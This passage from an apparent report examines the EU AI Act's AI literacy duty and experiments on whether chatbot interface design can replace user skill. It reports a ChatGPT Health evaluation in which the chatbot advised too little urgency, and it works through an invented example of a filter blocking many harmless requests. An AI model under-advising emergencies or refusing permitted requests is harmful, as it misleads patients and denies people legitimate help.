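The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (November 2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, would have removed this duty from organisations and required the Commission and the member states to foster AI literacy instead. Deployers of high-risk systems, the category that the Act regulates most strictly, would still have had separate training duties.

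The final law kept the duty on organisations but weakened it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires them to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Commission and the member states must help, for example by offering training and information. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the law took effect on 27 July 2026 and also postpones the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems.

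In *EU AI Act* (2026), AI Campus, a German provider of free AI courses, welcomed the decision to keep the AI literacy duty. The practical change may be small, because the original wording already required only an organisation's best efforts. Muñoz-Gallego (2026), in *Artículo 4 del Reglamento Europeo de Inteligencia Artificial*, reports that no course or certificate guarantees compliance by itself.

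### Whether the duty reduces errors

Lawmakers justified changing Article 4 on grounds of cost and suitability, not on how many mistakes people make with AI. In a draft, the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, called the general duty both ineffective and burdensome for smaller companies. The preamble to the final law repeats the point about burden but drops the charge of ineffectiveness, saying only that strict duties would not suit every kind of organisation. It gives no figures on errors to support either the old duty or the new one.

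The European Commission did not prepare an impact assessment for its proposal. It described the amendments as technical and saw no policy options that it could meaningfully test and compare. It did consult companies and other interested parties, who could say what compliance cost them but probably not how many wrong answers their staff accepted. The EU also collected AI literacy practices through two surveys, according to data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI*. Organisations can use the collection to learn what others teach, but course descriptions don't show whether the courses work.

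The effect of the EU's AI literacy duty would be difficult to measure now because it began in every member state on the same day, leaving none without it for comparison. Comparing errors before and after February 2025 would also pick up other changes, such as wider use of AI and better models.

An employer could get better evidence by training some teams before others, in random order, and testing them all on AI output that contains known errors. The revised Article 4 requires measures but not results, so an organisation can comply without running such a test.

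## Whether interface design can replace user skill

Interface design can reach everyone who uses a chatbot, including people who would never take a course. Some designs rely on users to be careful, for example by showing a warning or a link to check. Others require less care because the chatbot asks for a fact the user left out or the company removes a risky option. Warnings and highlighted text have mostly made people accept less AI advice, whether it was right or wrong. Links to good sources have done more to help people tell right advice from wrong. Designs that require less care look more promising, but researchers have seldom measured whether people who use them make better decisions.

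### A disclaimer, highlighted words and a withheld answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people more careful. They asked 400 American adults to answer two difficult logic questions from the Law School Admission Test and to estimate from photographs how many chickpeas were in one jar and how many jellybeans were in another. People answered each question alone, then answered again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Good and bad advice were about equally common, and correct answers earned a small bonus.

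One group saw advice with an explanation. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. For a third, the researchers highlighted the words the model had been least certain of. The fourth group got the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out what it implied. The table covers only the cases where the advice on a logic question contradicted the person's first answer.

| Version of the advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discrimination |
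|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Final answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

People accepted less wrong advice with all three designs, though the drop with the disclaimer was of borderline statistical significance. They may also have accepted less right advice when the design highlighted words or withheld the answer, but those drops could be due to chance. Bo and colleagues' main measure was the ratio between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. Only the disclaimer improved this ratio significantly on the logic questions, and no design improved it on the jars.

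The disclaimer's success is weak evidence that disclaimers work. Bo and colleagues compared this ratio 12 times, because they tried three definitions of reliance on the jars. If no design had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one looked significant. The participants also saw the disclaimer on only four answers, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a fixed message.

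*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review, found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the designs it covered. In one experiment, the message that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better and helped people catch errors in three fields. But those descriptions are much easier to write for a system with one job than for a chatbot that accepts any request.

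Highlighting the words a model is uncertain about may lead users to check the wrong ones. A model can be uncertain only because two words, such as "large" and "big", would both fit, and it can be nearly certain of a wrong date. People who saw the highlighting also rated ChatGPT's advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw the plain version did.

Making people answer before they see the AI's answer is another way to slow them down, and earlier research found that such designs can reduce overreliance. Everyone in Bo's experiment answered first, so the results can't show how much this helped. It clearly wasn't enough, since people given plain advice still dropped their own answer for a wrong one 56% of the time. This is somewhat understandable, because only 36% of the first answers to the logic questions were right. After the advice, 46% were right, but 62% would have been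 if everyone had chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

### Explanations and links

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested two features that many chatbots already have. The researchers gave 308 Americans eight factual questions each, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with an answer from an imaginary chatbot called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. Some answers had a paragraph of explanation, some had three links to sources, some had both and some had neither.

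| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

The negative figures arise because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of an earlier group had answered correctly. Theta's wrong answers therefore often matched what people already believed, which makes agreement a poor measure of how far people followed Theta. The differences between the rows still show what each feature added.

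Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Links also added about 30 seconds to the time people spent on a question when Theta was wrong and about 11 seconds when it was right, so much of the extra effort went to the questions where it was useful.

People opened a link only 22% to 28% of the time. Some wrote that they trusted an answer more just because it had links, or distrusted one that had none. That habit wouldn't protect them from a chatbot that adds links to every answer. The links were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues found that all of them were real and relevant and tended to be accurate, whereas other researchers have found that AI search engines often cite sources that don't support their claims.

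People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. One explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Only three explanations had contradictions like this, and they were easy to notice in a short paragraph. Kim and colleagues suggest that products could highlight inconsistencies. But if software can find a contradiction, it may be better to correct the answer before anyone reads it.

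Which feature helps most depends on how often the chatbot is right. The table uses the rates from the experiment to estimate how many final answers would be correct with a less accurate and a more accurate chatbot. It assumes that the chatbot's accuracy would not change how often people agree with its right answers or its wrong ones.

| What comes with the answer | Chatbot right 50% of the time | Chatbot right 95% of the time |
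|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.5% | 64.9% |
| Explanation | 47.7% | 75.2% |
| Links | 52.6% | 71.3% |
| Explanation and links | 51.5% | 77.1% |

Explanations alone give better results than links alone once the chatbot is right more than about 75% of the time, because they lead people to accept more right answers than wrong ones. A feature that increases overreliance can therefore still improve results when the chatbot is accurate. This reasoning assumes that all errors are equally harmful. For drug doses, where accepting one wrong answer could do more harm than rejecting many right ones, links alone might still be safer.

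### Adjusting to the user's trust

A warning aimed at people who trust AI too much can discourage people who already trust it too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) built an assistant that responds differently to the two groups. Participants answered 30 school science questions with help from a small Llama model. After each question, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant out of 10. The assistant then added reasons why its next answer might be wrong if the rating was above 8, or why it might be right if the rating was below 5.

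| Measure | Ordinary assistant | Assistant that adjusts to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Correct final decisions when trust was high or low | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Each version had only 30 users, but experiments with a simulated assistant, including one with doctors, gave similar results. Before any adjustment, doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Showing the reasons against an answer only to trusting users helped more than showing them every time. A forced ten-second pause also improved trusting users' decisions. A false message that the AI was "thinking" did not help distrustful users.

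An ordinary chatbot can't easily copy this design because its users don't rate their trust after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of right and wrong answers instead. Their best method for detecting high trust scored 0.495 out of 1, which could mean that it missed half of the moments of high trust and that half of its detections were wrong. Users at home also seldom learn immediately whether an answer was right, so their trust may develop differently.

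The design also assumes that high trust is a mistake. That was reasonable for the simulated assistants, which were right only 64% to 71% of the time, about as often as the participants working alone. With an assistant that is right 98% of the time, 98 of every 100 added warnings would cast doubt on a right answer. Srinivasan and Thomason accept that high trust may be less of a problem with a much more accurate assistant.

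### Chatbots that ask for missing facts

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional. A chatbot that interviews its users could take over much of the work of asking a good question.

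*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a health chatbot developed at Google that asks users questions before answering. In the first of four studies, ten people brought their own health questions to two versions, one that answered immediately and one that first asked questions for about four turns. Eight people preferred the second version.

The second study went worse. Only one of ten participants directly answered the chatbot's questions, which came at the end or in the middle of long answers. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. Sayres and colleagues then put the answer and the questions in separate columns.

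In the last study, 130 Americans tried both the new chatbot and an ordinary version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The new chatbot asked a specific follow-up question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary one. People found the new one more helpful and better tailored to them, but they had no clear preference when asked which chatbot they would use next time.

Sayres and colleagues changed the layout and the questions together, so the study can't separate their effects. It also measured people's opinions, not the quality of the advice. The large trial with Fitbit users is better evidence that drawing out more information improves accuracy, but neither study measured whether people then made better decisions about their care.

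*CARE-Bench* argues that a vague message such as "I feel dizzy" may call for one targeted question and a brief safety precaution, not a long reply with the question at the end. The short instruction that led Hua and colleagues' models to ask questions before giving home-care advice also told them to write a summary that the patient could read to a nurse or doctor. The models wrote one in 10 of 12 conversations with the instruction and in none without it. Such a summary could help people who forget or misjudge what to report, but Hua and colleagues did not rate the summaries' quality.

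### Answers that fit the person

Advice that is safe for most people can be dangerous for a few. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about health and money. Health and finance professionals invented people who might ask these questions, with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable person might have a low income, large debts, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to. Another language model then rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, first without a description of the person asking and then with one.

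Without the description, the replies scored about 5, which counts as safe. With it, the score fell to about 3, or somewhat unsafe, for highly vulnerable people, and stayed the same or rose slightly for the least vulnerable. A safety test based on an average user would miss this difference.

Kempermann and colleagues then added personal facts to the questions. With five facts, the score for highly vulnerable people rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from the rater who didn't know the person. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts professionals considered most relevant and the facts ordinary users said they would mention. For health questions, the two lists shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts.

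People may therefore know which broad facts about themselves matter, even though participants in the Oxford experiment left out important symptoms. But picking facts from a list of 14, as these people did, is easier than thinking of them while typing a question. People may also reveal different facts from the ones they say they would.

The remaining gap doesn't prove that the models failed to use what they knew. The rater saw the whole profile, while the models saw at most five facts, so some replies may have lost marks over facts the models never received. A useful further test would give the models the full profile too. Human experts should also check the ratings, since Kempermann and colleagues did not validate their rater against expert judgement.

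A chatbot with memory could get more of a user's profile without asking them. For its safety ratings, *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* built profiles from people's earlier conversations, keeping lasting traits and discarding one-off events. A product could use a similar profile to adapt its answers.

Another approach is to make the answer conditional. *The Severance Problem* (2026) scores replies highest when they take a clear position, use all the relevant available facts and say how the advice depends on important unknowns. A reply about salt substitutes could warn that those containing potassium can be dangerous for people with kidney disease. The user would then only have to recognise that the warning applies to them, which is easier than knowing in advance that kidney disease matters.

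### Shared conversations in search results

Sometimes a company can prevent a mistake by removing the option that leads to it. In 2025, ChatGPT users who created a public link to a conversation could also tick a box to make the conversation discoverable. The explanation that it could then appear in web searches was in smaller text. In July of that year, Fast Company reported that a Google search had turned up nearly 4,500 shared conversations, some about very personal matters.

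OpenAI removed the option almost immediately. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, called it a short-lived experiment and said it created too many opportunities for people to share things by accident. The company also worked to get the conversations out of search results.

OpenAI could have blamed users, since they had to tick the box themselves, and written a guide to sharing, but this would have helped only those who read it before they shared something. A clearer label might have prevented some accidents, though the wording of Chrome's connection warning made much less difference than its layout. Removing the option to make shared conversations searchable protected even people who knew nothing about search engines, and users lost little because they could still send a link to a friend. The removal did not help anyone whose conversation a stranger had already copied.

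Few risks are this easy to remove, because few options have a single function that most people can do without.

A safer default is a milder change than removing an option, because it protects people who do nothing and still lets others choose the option. Claude Cowork's setting that stops the agent from deleting files would protect more people if it were on from the start. Users who wanted the agent to delete something could then allow it for that job. However, people who have to turn off a protection every day may leave it off.

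### The case for narrower tools

If an open text box is hard to make safe, companies could instead offer tools with a fixed purpose, such as one for recipes and another for tax returns. Designers of a narrow tool can list the tasks where a mistake would be serious and test those tasks with users, as the FDA asks makers of medical devices to do. They can also restrict the tool to checked sources. Users may learn its weaknesses more easily because it has fewer ways to fail.

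A narrow tool's purpose also suggests why the user is asking. Designers of a diet tool can assume that a person who wants to replace chloride intends to eat the replacement, so the man with bromism would not have had to mention it.

The main argument against narrow tools is that a person's problem can span several subjects. His question was about chemistry as well as diet, so he might have opened a chemistry tool, which could reasonably have suggested bromide. Choosing the right tool would then be another skill for users to learn. Early versions of Google's health chatbot had a similar limitation. Sayres and colleagues built them to explain the causes of symptoms, but many participants also wanted to know how to manage a condition, and getting useful answers took more prompting. The team broadened later versions.

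A narrow purpose doesn't guarantee accurate answers either. Blanchard and colleagues discuss *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a customer relied on misleading information from the airline's website chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity and held the airline responsible, even though another page on its website had the correct information. The customer used the chatbot in 2022, so it probably wasn't based on a large language model, but a newer chatbot could also misstate a company's rules.

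ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, is a more recent example. Hua and colleagues cite an evaluation in which, in more than half of the emergency cases, it told people to get medical attention within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the message mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* attributes such errors partly to how researchers set up the test. Even so, the evaluation gives no reason to think that labelling a chatbot as a health service makes it safe.

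The best argument for open-ended tools is that they help people with problems that no specialized tool covers. Someone who has just lost a parent may need help with a letter to a bank, a pension form and a eulogy on the same evening. With narrow tools, they would have to find three and explain the death to each. If a company offered only narrow tools, many people would probably go to a competitor's general one.

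A general chatbot can also apply stricter rules only to the subjects that need them. Hua and colleagues' instruction applies only when someone describes physical symptoms, so the chatbot would answer other requests, such as one for a limerick, as usual. Users can still type every request into the same text box, and the designers have a narrower set of tasks to test. However, the chatbot still has to recognise the subject, and a question about replacing chloride would not trigger the instruction because it mentions no symptoms.

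### What these designs cost

The most obvious drawback is the extra time. When Bo and colleagues withheld the final answer about the jars, people spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as people who saw the plain version. If a design takes more effort than the answer is worth, people may stop using it or work around it. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of how AI assistants affect people other than their users, notes that frequent requests for confirmation can become disruptive.

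Strict designs can also refuse harmless requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in every 1,000 questions about household chemicals would lead to an injury, and that a filter blocks 90% of the dangerous questions and 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 questions, it would block 90 dangerous ones and 1,998 harmless ones, or about 22 harmless questions for each injury it might prevent.

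Refusing a request could be worthwhile if it wastes a minute of the user's time and could prevent an injury that means weeks in hospital, but not if the people refused include parents whose child has just swallowed something. Asking about the user's purpose would usually inconvenience harmless users less than refusing them, though it would work only if people answered truthfully.

Designs that adapt to users have to collect information about them, some of which may be private. A chatbot that stores a question about antidepressants might mention them months later, when someone else is looking at the screen. It might also wrongly assume the user takes them, when the question was on behalf of a friend. The review of assistants that affect other people warns that adapting to context can require more sensing and lead to misjudged situations. Srinivasan and Thomason raise the more troubling possibility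 that a company could use a model of someone's trust to manipulate them. For example, a company that earns money from recommendations could target people who rarely question them. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the assistant is tracking their trust.

People may also get less practice in judging answers. If the interface catches most errors, users may be as unprepared for one it misses as operators of the simulated spacecraft were for their first failure. A design that gives hints might preserve more skill than one that silently corrects everything, though the fraction experiments are only weak evidence for this. No experiment has compared the two designs over months of ordinary use. For many tasks, losing this skill would hardly matter.

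### Which skills design has replaced

Interface design has made the most progress in replacing part of the skill of asking, as in the trial with Fitbit users. Users still have to notice the tool's questions and know the answers, and only they can say what they plan to do.

When people reveal a plan, current models often respond well. In the scripted cases, patients mentioned plans such as sleeping off their symptoms or massaging a leg that might have a blood clot. Hua and colleagues found that the models corrected the plan in eight of nine conversations without special instruction, and in all nine with it.

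The skill of checking answers has proved harder to replace. Links were the most successful feature in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but people who had them still agreed with 68% of the wrong answers. Links make checking quicker, but users still have to open them and understand the pages they lead to. Software could do more of the checking by comparing an answer with reliable sources before showing it to the user. That would reduce the errors users see, but it wouldn't make them better at catching the rest.

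Automatic checks on agents have replaced some supervision because, in tests, they stop most harmful actions without asking the user. But they can't determine what the user would have wanted when the user didn't specify it in the request.

Evidence that design can replace user skill is scarcest for the skill of abstaining. A chatbot can tell someone to see a doctor, but the ChatGPT Health evaluation suggests it may do so with too little urgency. Refusing to answer is more forceful, but it doesn't get the person to a hospital. A frightened person who wants to hear that nothing is wrong can ignore the advice, or open another chatbot and describe their symptoms as milder than they are.
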